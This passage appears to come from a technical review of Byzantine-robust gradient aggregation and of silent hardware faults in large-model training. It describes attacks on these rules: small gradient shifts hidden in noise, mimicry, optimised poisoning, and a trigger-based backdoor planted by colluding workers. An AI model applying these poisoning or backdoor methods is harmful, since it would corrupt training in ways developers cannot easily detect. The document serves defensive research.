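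Their example for the median has three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two bad ones, −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. When just under half the workers are bad and they send very low values, the median equals the lowest honest value. If *f* of *n* workers are bad, that value is on average at least σ/√(*n − f* − 1) below the true gradient. With 12 bad workers out of 25 this is 0.29σ, so the median has the wrong sign, on average, for any parameter whose true gradient is smaller than that. The attack therefore gets easier late in training, when gradients are small.

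Krum can fail when bad values are close to zero. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three bad ones send −0.1. The bad values are identical and close to the two lowest honest values, so Krum returns −0.1. Krum's theorem rules this out only when honest gradients have very little noise, below about 1/59 of the true gradient's length if 11 of 25 workers are bad.

Xie and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. After a period of normal training, they replaced some workers' gradients with the average honest gradient times a negative number, using 12 bad workers against the median and 11 against Krum. The median failed when the multiplier was large in magnitude, and Krum failed when it was small. Sending zeros was enough to stall training with the median. With 25 workers, 12 and 11 are the largest numbers of bad workers the two rules can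 tolerate, so the experiments provide little evidence about a single bad replica.

Earlier tests had used easier attacks. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a very large reversed gradient, which Krum rejects. Yin and colleagues tested the median against flipped labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that the flipped labels probably put bad values on both sides of the honest ones.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) used optimisation to design attacks instead of following fixed recipes. They studied federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones or hospital computers, train one model without sharing their private data. In each round the attacker works out which way the combined model would move without interference, then searches for submissions that push it as far as possible the other way. Against Krum,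 the attack raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 0.11 to 0.75. Attacks built for one rule also worked, to varying degrees, against others, so keeping the rule secret gives limited protection.

These results are consistent with the theorems. Fang and colleagues explain that a guarantee "of order 1/√*b*" ignores constant factors, so an error a hundred times larger still satisfies it. They also tried discarding submissions that raised the loss on held-out examples, which stopped their attack on the trimmed mean but not the one on Krum.

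### Why a larger model leaves more room

Suppose each entry of an honest gradient carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. Two honest gradients then differ by about √2·σ in a typical entry, so their squared distance over *d* entries is about 2*d*σ². Let one bad worker send the honest mean plus *z*σ in every entry. This vector has no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest gradient is about (1 + *z*²)*d*σ². For any *z* below 1 that is less than 2*d*σ², and Krum gives the bad vector a better score than any honest gradient. A single worker can carry out this attack if it has a good estimate of the honest mean.

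The whole shift has length *z*√*d*·σ, and the attacker chooses its direction. Honest gradients spread by only about σ along any fixed direction, but a rule based on total distance allows a shift of up to √*d*·σ. Bulyan's second stage catches the single-entry version of this attack, which *Cronus* (2019) also describes, but not a shift spread evenly over all the entries.

The median lets less corruption through, but one bad replica out of 128 can still move it by about 0.01σ in each entry. Over 405 billion entries, these shifts form a vector about 6,000σ long.

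How much this matters depends on the true gradient *g*, which also has *d* entries. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) gives the angle α in Krum's guarantee as sin α = η√*d*·σ/‖*g*‖, so α would not increase with model size if ‖*g*‖ grew as fast as √*d*. Real gradient noise is also far from independent across parameters, so the effective *d* is probably much smaller than the parameter count. But the attacker still has an advantage in a single chosen direction, which is the one that matters for a targeted change.

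### Failure when every worker is honest

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, show that the median, the geometric median and Krum can fail even with no bad workers. These rules estimate the middle of the submitted gradients, which differs from the mean when the distribution is lopsided. For example, if values of *x* ≥ 1 occur with density 3/*x*⁴, the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26. Adding workers does not close the gap, although larger batches narrow it.

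In one experiment, 16 honest workers trained on handwritten digits, with half the images from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Each worker computed its gradient from one image. Krum and both medians kept returning gradients typical of the two most common classes, and their accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the share of the data in those classes. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

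Karimireddy and colleagues warn about language tasks in particular, because their gradients tend to have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are common. A rough calculation for the main stage of Llama 3 training suggests how a median could fail on such tasks. A language model looks up a vector for each input token, and the gradient of that vector is exactly zero in any batch where the token does not occur. Each replica processed about 131,000 tokens per step, so a token that makes up one in 300,000 would occur in about 35% of the replicas' batches. The other 65% would send zeros, so the median would be zero and the vector would almost never change, whereas an average would update it at every step. A median is therefore likely to lose information about rare words, minority languages and specialist notation, even when no chip is faulty.

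### Momentum and clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that rules using only the current step's gradients cannot be repaired against small, repeated shifts. Their result covers any method whose output stays the same if the workers' names are shuffled at every step, which includes all the rules so far. With a fraction δ of bad workers, there is a bowl-shaped loss function with curvature μ on which such a method keeps an excess loss of order δσ²/μ, however long it runs. The server can detect a shift hidden by the noise at each step only if it tracks each worker over time.

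Worker momentum does this cheaply. Instead of its latest gradient *gᵢ*, worker *i* sends a running average,

*mᵢ* ← (1 − β)*gᵢ* + β*mᵢ*.

With β = 0.9, the momentum average covers roughly the last ten steps. If the true gradient changes little over that time, averaging reduces the variance of the honest noise by a factor of 19 and its standard deviation by a factor of more than four. A constant shift of one σ stays the same size, so it falls well outside the honest spread. The attacker can still use a smaller shift, so momentum reduces the size of the shifts that can go undetected but doesn't eliminate them. The proof relies on β being closer to 1 in longer runs.

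With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared gradient norm after *T* steps is of order √(σ²(1/*n* + δ)/*T*), which goes to zero. Ignoring constants, one bad replica out of 128 doubles the number of steps needed, and twelve increase it 13-fold. The theorem assumes that the same workers stay bad throughout training. If the bad set can change at every step, no algorithm converges. A defective chip fits the assumption reasonably well, unless the scheduler moves it to another replica.

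Centred clipping deals with the lopsided distributions. The server starts from a guess *v*, usually the previous step's result, and moves towards each worker's vector by at most a radius τ:

*v* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Vᵢ − v*) · min(1, τ/‖*Vᵢ − v*‖).

In the seven-worker example with *v* = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the two bad values of −10 are each clipped to 0.5, and the result is 0.87. If the bad workers send 0.8 instead, no value is more than τ from *v*, so nothing is clipped and the result is the plain average, 0.96. Honest gradients from the tail of the distribution keep most of the influence they would lose under the median.

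On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, centred clipping plus momentum came close to attack-free accuracy against both the small-shift attack (5 bad workers) and inner-product manipulation (11). The proof guarantees much less than these results. It covers at most 10% bad workers and bounds the squared error by 4,000δρ², where δ is the fraction of bad workers and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. For one bad replica out of 128, that allows an error of more than 5ρ, though Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) note in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* that the analysis also needs a clipping radius matched to the honest spread, which the server does not know. In the CIFAR-10 tests, radii from 0.1 to 1,000 gave similar accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the same would hold for a language model.

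Variance reduction cuts the noise further. A typical method computes the gradient of the same batch at both the old and the new parameters, so most of the noise cancels in the difference. This takes about twice the work per step. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes the guarantees of one such method, Byz-VR-MARINA, as the best available.

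### When workers hold different data

In federated learning, honest gradients also differ because each worker always trains on its own kind of data. Krum's guarantees assume that honest gradients cluster tightly, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that differences in data between workers break this assumption. An attacker can then do damage by copying an honest gradient. If both bad workers in the example copy the honest 0.7, Krum returns 0.7. If this happens at every step, the model trains mostly on one worker's data, and no test on the gradients can distinguish the copies from the original.

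Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) call this the mimic attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent. The first two columns are for 20 honest workers and a dataset with classes of unequal size, and the last two are for 25 workers, five of them copying.

| Rule | All honest, same data | All honest, different data | Mimic attack, same data | Mimic attack, different data |
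|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Their remedy, bucketing, puts the workers into random groups of *s*, averages the gradients within each group and applies the robust rule to the averages, which have *s* times less variance than the original gradients. For the rare token in the Llama 3 calculation, groups of four would raise the share of non-zero inputs from 35% to about 82%, so the median would start to update the token's vector. But one bad worker spoils its whole group. With 128 replicas in 32 groups, 16 bad replicas could spoil half of the groups, so the median would tolerate 15 bad replicas instead of 63.

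With a suitable bucket size *s*, bucketing makes the error of Krum and the geometric median proportional to δ, the fraction of bad workers, so the error is zero when there are none. The server needs an upper bound on δ to choose *s*. For the coordinate-wise median, the error bound still grows with the gradient's dimension *d*.

Because the groups are random, some steps will have unlucky ones. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that bucketing therefore cannot guarantee lower variance at every step, and an attacker can do the most harm on the steps where it fails. The paper instead uses nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its *n − f* nearest vectors, including itself, before the robust rule runs. If the bad workers send −10 in the seven-worker example, the five values nearest to each honest value are the honest ones, so all five become 1.02. The −10s become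 −3.48, and the median returns exactly 1.02. If the bad workers send 0.8, mixing averages the 0.8s into the honest values, so some bias remains. Like Krum, mixing requires the distance between every pair of gradients and a bound on *f*.

### Normalised steps

Most convergence proofs also assume that a single constant *L* limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, throughout the run. In neural networks this rate tends to rise with the size of the gradient, so a step that is safe in a flat region can overshoot in a steep one. A weaker assumption, (*L*₀, *L*₁)-smoothness, allows a rate of up to *L*₀ + *L*₁‖∇*f*‖, where ∇*f* is the gradient of the loss.

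Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, combine worker momentum with a robust rule and then rescale the result to length one before multiplying it by the step size. Bad workers can still turn the update, but they can't lengthen it. Apart from a term that shrinks with the square of the step size, the loss falls whenever the error in the combined vector is less than half the length of the true gradient. After *K* steps, the smallest expected gradient norm is at most of order

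*K*^(−1/4) + 4κζ,

where κ is a robustness coefficient like κ*, but for plain instead of squared distances, and ζ measures how much the workers' data differ. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many steps. The second never shrinks, but it is zero if all workers draw from the same data.

Bolatov and colleagues tested the method with 3 bad workers out of 20. On handwritten digits, with data that differed between workers, it reached 86% accuracy against reversed gradients, compared with 82% for the best alternative, and was about level under the other attacks. They also trained a character-level language model with 0.4 million parameters on Shakespeare. Its perplexity ended between 10 and 11 in most cases, usually slightly better than without normalisation. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing the next character from 10 equally likely options out of 65, so the models had not learned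 much.

Malinovsky and colleagues extend the idea to Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of the update across the directions of each weight matrix, and they find the same kind of floor when data differ. Under the attacks they tried, their largest language model ended with lower perplexity when trained with Muon than with plain or normalised gradient steps. That model has 38 million parameters, about ten thousand times fewer than Llama 3 405B.

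### Does shuffling the data solve the problem?

Inside one company's data centre, where replicas share the same shuffled text, ζ is close to zero, so the 4κζ floor largely disappears. The mimic attack also loses most of its effect. In the table, every rule stays within three points of the average when the workers share the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues cite methods that overcome differences between workers' data when the server holds the whole training set, for example when training on a public cloud.

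Even with shuffled data, honest gradients differ within each step because each replica samples different text. The attack by Baruch and colleagues and the proof that memoryless rules fail both assume identically distributed data, and the rare-token calculation assumes perfect shuffling. In the main stage of Llama 3 training, each replica read 16 sequences per step, so two replicas could easily have processed text on completely different subjects. Larger batches per replica reduce this sampling noise, but they don't remove differences caused by giving replicas permanently different data. For a fixed total batch, using fewer replicas therefore reduces the noise that can mask a bad gradient, but also leaves fewer honest replicas to outvote it.

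### What a convergence guarantee leaves out

All these theorems concern the average loss over the training data, or the gradient of that average, so they guarantee little about how the model behaves on any particular input. If a trigger phrase never occurs in the training text, two models that respond to it in opposite ways can have exactly the same training loss. If the phrase accounts for one token in a billion and the wrong response adds 20 to the loss each time, the average rises by 0.00000002.

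Baruch and colleagues tested this gap with a backdoor. Twelve of 51 workers trained the model to give a chosen label to any image with a bright square in one corner, while keeping their parameters within 0.2σ of the honest mean. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were:

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Marked images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 59.6 | – |
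| Average | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 51.9 | 84.3 |

On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time under all three robust rules and lowered accuracy by less than one point, too little for most developers to notice. With averaging, it worked only 37% of the time at this setting, but a larger shift raised that to 100%.

Karimireddy and colleagues do not address backdoors in either paper, and in the 2021 paper they call defending against them an open challenge when workers hold different data. A backdoor attack requires bad workers that keep training on the trigger. A worn-out chip will not do that, so this gap matters mainly when someone corrupts the gradients deliberately.

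## What do faulty accelerators do to real training runs?

Errors from a worn-out chip are not deliberate, so they are unlikely to match the carefully sized shifts that get past Krum or the median. The protection a run needs against such chips depends on how often they return wrong numbers and how those errors change a replica's gradient. Engineers at ByteDance published two studies of their own clusters in July 2026, and since 2025 several groups have trained small models on defective or deliberately corrupted hardware.

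### How often chips return wrong numbers

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, software that rechecks suspicious computations while ByteDance's training jobs run. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it confirmed 18 incidents of silent data corruption (SDC) from 13 GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Extrapolating these rates to the 16,384 GPUs used in the main stage of Llama 3 training gives about one incident every five days and about one new faulty GPU every week.

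*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google estimated one SDC event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta's six interruptions in 54 days come to one every nine days. The three companies' figures are within a factor of three of each other, but the companies did not count the same thing. Meta counted interruptions, whereas only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents led to a visible failure such as an invalid loss value. If we count only those three, ByteDance's interval would be about 30 days for a cluster of the same size.

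ByteDance's rate also fell during the deployment. Lei and colleagues counted 13 incidents in the first half and five in the second, as engineers took faulty GPUs out of service. If both halves covered the same number of GPU-hours, the time between incidents on 16,384 GPUs would have grown from about three and a half days to about nine days. All these figures probably miss some faults. AEGIS checks only a sample of certain operations, though other methods, such as replaying whole training tasks, found only one more faulty GPU.

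In one of the incidents, the loss and gradient norm of a job on about 10,000 GPUs spiked sharply, and both became smooth again after engineers removed one GPU and resumed training. A single chip can therefore visibly disturb the gradient averaged across an entire cluster.

### What the faulty chips are like

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Thirteen had interrupted training jobs, and the other ten had failed when engineers tested them with real training workloads.

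Only a quarter of the faults appeared during testing before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% around one year. Errors usually became more frequent once they had started. The vendor's explanation is that sustained heavy computation slowly changes the circuits' electrical resistance, which would make this a form of ageing. A chip that passes every test on arrival may therefore still develop a fault during a long run.

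Zheng and colleagues measured how often a defective GPU erred by replaying the workload that had first triggered an alert. The share of replays with a wrong result ranged from 10⁻⁶% (one in 100 million) to 100%. Synthetic stress tests, which typically run large matrix multiplications in a loop, missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's diagnostics caught two of eight faulty machines. The diagnostics' reported success rate in an earlier ByteDance system was about 70%, and Lei and colleagues think their rate was lower because stress tests had already removed the chips that fail easily.

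Stress tests miss so many chips partly because the errors depend on the data. Zheng and colleagues multiplied matrices on three of the GPUs while varying the size of the inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, two gave wrong results over the whole range, but the third went wrong only when the inputs fell within certain bands, and then by less than 0.001. Errors also depend on the number format and the circuit. The four GPUs that first failed in a plain matrix multiplication all handled the 16-bit formats common in training correctly but failed in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. By contrast, Lei and colleagues found a GPU in which one unit got a 16-bit matrix instruction wrong, while ordinary arithmetic circuits in the same unit gave the right answer for the same inputs. The wrong values appeared mostly in groups of four neighbours, at regular intervals across the output.

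The errors are intermittent, even with identical inputs. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with the same settings on one faulty GPU, and only one run diverged from the others. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that operation 920,000 times. The GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large value with the opposite sign, or infinity instead of the correct result, −8.58 × 10²⁰. Engineers in the study by Zheng and colleagues restarted a suspicious job ten times from one checkpoint. At least six of the runs had loss spikes, at different steps each time.

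Monitoring a faulty accelerator can also make its errors less frequent. Zheng and colleagues found that two of the GPUs they studied made fewer errors while running extra monitoring code. Ma and colleagues found that one server rarely made errors when they paused to compare results after every module, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared results only once per step. Both groups suspect that monitoring changes the load or timing on the chip, so error rates measured in the laboratory may be lower than those in real training runs.

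ByteDance's two studies differ on whether memory is a source of corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error-correcting codes protect it, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that those codes did not report. Lei and colleagues saw no corruption in communication between GPUs, which has several layers of checks. Where an error occurs matters for robust aggregation, because an error in a replica's own computation is already in its gradient when the server compares it with the others.

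### How much of the error reaches the model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption (SDC). They paired each with a healthy server and ran the same training on both, using settings under which any two healthy servers produce bit-for-bit identical results.

The first test compared the outputs of individual modules within the model. Three of the faulty servers made no errors, while on the worst one nearly 3% of the values in one type of computation were wrong. Some were off by more than a hundred times the correct value. Much of this error was gone by the end of a training step. The gradient on the worst server differed from the correct one by at most 5.1% of its length, and on twelve of the fifteen servers the difference never exceeded 2%.

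Over a longer run the loss was almost the same on all the servers, but the parameters on the faulty servers drifted away from those on the healthy ones. Most drifted at similar rates, even though some servers made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly triggers the drift, which the training process then magnifies. The drift need not make the model worse. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy one, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been in a different order.

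On one task, the loss spiked and then recovered on several servers, but on one of them a spike came near the end of training, and the finished model got every test question wrong.

These experiments used one server at a time, so no gradients from healthy replicas diluted the errors. The main Llama 3 layout averages 128 gradients, so a 5.1% error in one of them would shift the average by about 0.04% of a gradient's length.

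In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults on a healthy GPU by flipping chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect on the final loss. Faults in the forward pass had little effect, but some faults in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 10² and 10¹⁹.

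Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit, prevented most of the harm from these spikes. But if the norm is infinite, clipping divides by infinity and sets the whole gradient to zero, so the optimizer moves on momentum alone. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that one bad replica in a data-parallel run could waste the work of all the others for that step in this way, but they did not test this.

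The damage depended on how often the faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, and 4.33 with faults in one out of a hundred. At one in a thousand, the effect disappeared. In longer runs with frequent faults, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Losing that much progress once in five days would matter little. The greater risk is a chip that stays in service for weeks and keeps producing faults.

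Exponent errors may also be uncommon. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and collected 600 million wrong values. About 51% were zeros, 48% were other finite numbers, and only 1% were infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation). Exponent bits flipped least often. If real chips behave like this, most hardware errors should have little effect, which fits ByteDance's experience, where 15 of 18 incidents were silent.

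The share of zeros may be lower in real training. The test programs' output memory started at zero, so a skipped write left a zero, but in a real job it might leave old data. A single fault in the control logic could also corrupt 20% to 75% of one processor block's output, so a few such faults may account for much of the total.

### Why query and key faults leave lasting damage

Some errors barely change the loss but still affect the model for a long time. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was typical of faults in the queries and keys of attention, the part of a language model that lets each token use information from earlier ones.

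For each token, the model computes a query and compares it with the keys of the other tokens. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the output is 1.3. A corrupted query affects all three scores and might change the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The output is then 2.7, which is wrong but still between 1 and 3, so its size doesn't reveal the error. If the fault instead changes the first value from 1 to a million and leaves the weights unchanged, the output is about 800,000.

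The model then adds the attention output to a running total from earlier layers, which further hides an error in the queries or keys. The loss barely changes, but the backward pass computes gradients for a model that attended to the wrong tokens, and the update applies them to the parameters. A fault in the values raises the loss more at first, but later normalisation and clean updates gradually remove its effect.

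Xia and colleagues trained two models with about 130 million parameters each and corrupted 100,000 values in one layer at 1% of training steps. They recorded both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. Query and key faults caused modest peak changes but the largest remaining changes. This pattern held in one of the models when they varied the fault rate, the layer and the number of corrupted values.

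It is less clear how serious this is in practice. The runs continued for under 1,000 steps after the first faults, so "lasting" here means a short time compared with a training run of several months. Xia and colleagues also flipped four randomly chosen bits in each corrupted number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, about 96% of such corruptions change the exponent, which is far more than is realistic, judging by the simulations by Tung and colleagues.

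Altenbernd and colleagues found almost no lasting effect from forward-pass faults, even when the faults drove attention scores as high as 10²⁰. This may be compatible with Xia and colleagues' result, because their fault-free runs differed from one another by much less (about 0.0005 in the loss, compared with 0.006). Query and key faults could then cause small but persistent damage.

Xia and colleagues found that the location of the fault mattered much less in the backward pass. Flipping exponent bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. Flipping bit 3 changes a number by a factor of 256, and flipping bit 5 by about four billion. Gradients are usually small numbers whose exponents contain many zeros, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. That would explain the enormous gradient norms that Altenbernd and colleagues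 saw.

### How well do these faults fit the Byzantine model?

The Byzantine model is far more pessimistic than this evidence warrants. Zheng and colleagues describe defective GPUs as rare and independent. At ByteDance's rate, a 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs would accumulate about eight faulty GPUs even if nobody removed them, far too few to corrupt a majority of the 128 replicas.

Meta's long-document stage has only eight replicas, so it can tolerate far fewer faulty ones. Eight faulty GPUs placed at random would on average fall in about five of the replicas, leaving no honest majority. But most of these GPUs would not err at the same time. If each independently made an error in 1% of steps, the chance of four or more erring in the same step would be below one in a million. The realistic case is therefore one bad replica at a time, or occasionally two.

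The field evidence matches one assumption behind the convergence proof for worker momentum, that the same workers stay faulty. Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed was reproducible on the same GPU, although the gap between errors ranged from seconds to days. They restarted one faulty GPU, which then passed all its offline tests, but the fault returned a month later.

A faulty chip's errors are not strategic, but a defective circuit may corrupt the same positions repeatedly, so its errors may not cancel out over time as sampling noise does.

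A much weaker defence might therefore be enough, such as capping the length of each replica's gradient before averaging. This is centred clipping with the starting guess *v* set to zero. If the cap is twice the usual length, one bad replica out of 128 can shift the average by at most 2/128, or 1.6%, of that length. Unlike Krum, this method needs no estimate of the number of bad workers, and it leaves ordinary gradients unchanged. It would not stop an attacker who repeats small shifts, but the errors here come from broken chips rather than attackers.

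### Which faults would a robust rule reject?

A robust rule can help only with faults that make a replica's gradient look different from the others. The table's third column is an inference from the studies above and the properties of the rules.

| Fault | Effect on the replica's gradient | Robust rule | Plain average over 128 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent error in the backward pass | Norm can jump from about 2 to 10² or even 10¹⁹ | Rejects it | Small shift at the low end, ruined step at the high end |
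| NaN or infinity | Invalid entries | Rejects it if the software screens for invalid values | Invalid average |
| Typical fault on a defective server | Differs by up to about 5% | Lets it through | Shift of up to 0.04% |
| Wrong query or key | Probably ordinary in size | Probably lets it through | Small, possibly lasting error, diluted by averaging |
| Values replaced by zero | Somewhat shorter | Lets it through, and Krum may select it | Slightly shorter update |
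| Wrong count or index | None, because the job crashes | Never sees it | Job stops |
| Error in the parameter update | None, because it happens after aggregation | Cannot help | Replicas drift apart |

Zheng and colleagues describe a crash in a model that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A wrong token count made the software miscalculate a buffer size, and the job soon stopped with what looked like a programming error. They report that in such cases engineers often spend days or weeks looking for bugs before they suspect the hardware.

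The 5% case shows why most faults would go undetected. Let *s* be the typical length of the sampling noise in one replica's gradient. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2*s*², and a fault that adds an independent error of length *e* to one of them raises it to 2*s*² + *e*². If *s* is as long as the true gradient *g* and *e* is 5% of that length, the squared distance grows by about 0.1%. Distances between honest gradients probably vary by more than that, because the replicas read different text. Krum would also replace the average with a single replica's gradient, which has about eleven times the sampling noise of an average of 128.

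Zeros can be worse for Krum than for the average. Suppose a broad fault shrinks a replica's whole gradient to a fraction *c* of its correct value. Its squared distance from an honest gradient is then about

(1 − *c*)²‖*g*‖² + (1 + *c*²)*s*².

If the gradient is all zeros, *c* is 0 and the distance is ‖*g*‖² + *s*². This is less than 2*s*² whenever the noise is longer than the true gradient, which becomes more likely late in training. Krum would then select the zero vector and the model would not move, which could happen at every step if the fault persisted. Averaging would instead shorten the update by only 1/128. A fault that halves the gradient gets a better Krum score than the honest replicas sooner, once *s*² exceeds a third of ‖*g*‖². Few chips are likely to fail in exactly this way, but such a failure does not require an attacker.

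None of the training experiments described here tested a robust aggregation rule on faulty hardware. Ma and colleagues trained on single servers, and Altenbernd and colleagues on a single GPU. Xia and colleagues used six GPUs in data parallelism and compared several detectors, but they tested no alternative to averaging the gradients. In an unprotected one-billion-parameter model, corrupting ten numbers at a time over about 800 steps left the loss 0.017 higher, and corrupting 100,000 at a time made training diverge.

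Two of the studies compared replicas with one another, the basic idea behind the robust rules. For each layer, Xia and colleagues compared the change in activation size on one worker with the median change on the other workers. In their two models this caught 85% and 67% of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers, but only 35% and 15% of those that corrupted ten. Lei and colleagues compared a measure of numerical error across replicas and received 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with confirmed faults, six from one suspicious GPU whose fault they could not reproduce offline, and three were probably false alarms early in training.

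Monitoring only the loss or the gradient norm works less well. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults, monitoring the loss caught 16% of them and monitoring the gradient norm caught 17%, on average more than 100 steps after the fault.

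## Can these rules be run at frontier scale?

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean compare gradients before combining them, but in an all-reduce no machine ever holds two replicas' gradients side by side. Using these rules for a large model therefore requires replacing the all-reduce. The replacement uses more bandwidth and memory, discards data, and depends on chips that may themselves be faulty. We can estimate this overhead for the main stage of Llama 3 training, which had 128 replicas of 128 GPUs each.

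### Collecting 128 gradients

Most of the theory assumes that one central server receives every gradient. In 32-bit numbers, one Llama 3 gradient takes 405 billion × 4 bytes = 1.62 TB, so 128 of them take about 207 TB at every step, enough to fill the memory of about 2,600 GPUs. GPUs in Meta's cluster had 400-gigabit links, which carry 50 GB a second. A server with one such link would need about 69 minutes to receive everything, while a training step took roughly six seconds, estimated from the 400 trillion operations per second that each GPU sustained and a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

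Sharding the aggregation removes the bottleneck. Each GPU already holds only its own 12.7 GB of its replica's gradient, and one GPU in each of the other 127 replicas holds the matching part. These 128 GPUs cut their part into 128 slices of about 25 million entries (99 MB), and each GPU becomes the owner of one slice. A step then has three phases:

1. Each GPU sends every peer the slice which that peer owns.
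2. Each owner, now holding 128 versions of its slice, applies the rule. For the median, it sorts 128 values per entry and keeps the middle.
3. Each owner sends the result back to its 127 peers.

The total traffic is the same as for an ordinary ring all-reduce, but it takes different routes. The last row of the table assumes that Meta's replicas filled its pods one after another. Each pod is a block of 3,072 GPUs with full-speed links inside it.

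| Per GPU, per step | Ring all-reduce | Sharded median |
|---|---|---|
| Sent while combining | 12.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Sent while returning results | 12.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Extra memory | about 0.1 GB | up to 12.7 GB |
| Peers it sends to while combining | 1 | 127 |
| Share of combining traffic that leaves the pod | about 5% | about 83% |

The extra memory is 16% of an 80 GB GPU. The median and the trimmed mean can use much less if the GPUs exchange small pieces and free each one after combining it. Worker momentum, the main defence against small repeated shifts, needs another 12.7 GB because each replica must store a running average of its own gradient.

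Engineers already use this traffic pattern for other reasons. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes communication software that can replace the summing phase of an all-reduce with a direct exchange of slices, followed by a local sum. Because the GPUs do no arithmetic in transit, they can send 16-bit values and add them in 32-bit precision, which halves the traffic if the gradients were already 16-bit. Meta accumulated its gradients in 32 bits, so sending 16-bit values would lose some precision. *Echo* (2026) uses slice owners for the smaller all-reduces inside tensor parallelism, so that low-bit transfers round each value at most twice, however many GPUs take part. In either design, using a median would change only how the owner combines the values it receives.

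The main drawback is that more data has to travel between pods. Links between Meta's pods had only a seventh of the bandwidth available inside them. The slower links hardly affect a ring, which crosses between pods just six times. In the first phase of the sharded exchange, a typical GPU sends about 10 GB to other pods, which takes around 1.4 seconds at the reduced speed, compared with 0.25 seconds for the ring. That would lengthen a six-second step by up to a fifth, unless the GPUs can overlap the exchange with computation. Passing the slices round a ring without adding them would be far worse, since each one would travel about 64 hops on average.

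Using a robust rule also means giving up reduction inside the network. Some switches can add gradients as the data pass through, so each GPU sends its gradient once and receives the total once, which roughly halves its traffic. This works for sums because partial sums add up to the full sum, but the median of several medians is not generally the overall median. Averaging within each pod first would make the reduction local again, but it amounts to bucketing with groups of 24. One bad replica would then spoil its pod's average, and the median would be taken over only six values.

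### Why Krum needs every slice

The median and the trimmed mean treat each entry separately, so an owner can finish its slice without information from anyone else. Krum scores whole vectors. The squared distance between two gradients is the sum of the squared distances over their slices,

‖*Vᵢ − Vⱼ*‖² = Σₛ ‖*Vᵢ*[*s*] − *Vⱼ*[*s*]‖²,

and in the Llama 3 layout there are 16,384 slices, one on each GPU. Each owner therefore computes 8,128 partial distances, one per pair of replicas, and a small all-reduce over all the GPUs adds them up. This message is only about 33 kB. The arithmetic is also cheap once the GPUs share it, at around 15 milliseconds even at a tenth of the speed they sustained in training. All the GPUs then select the same replica.

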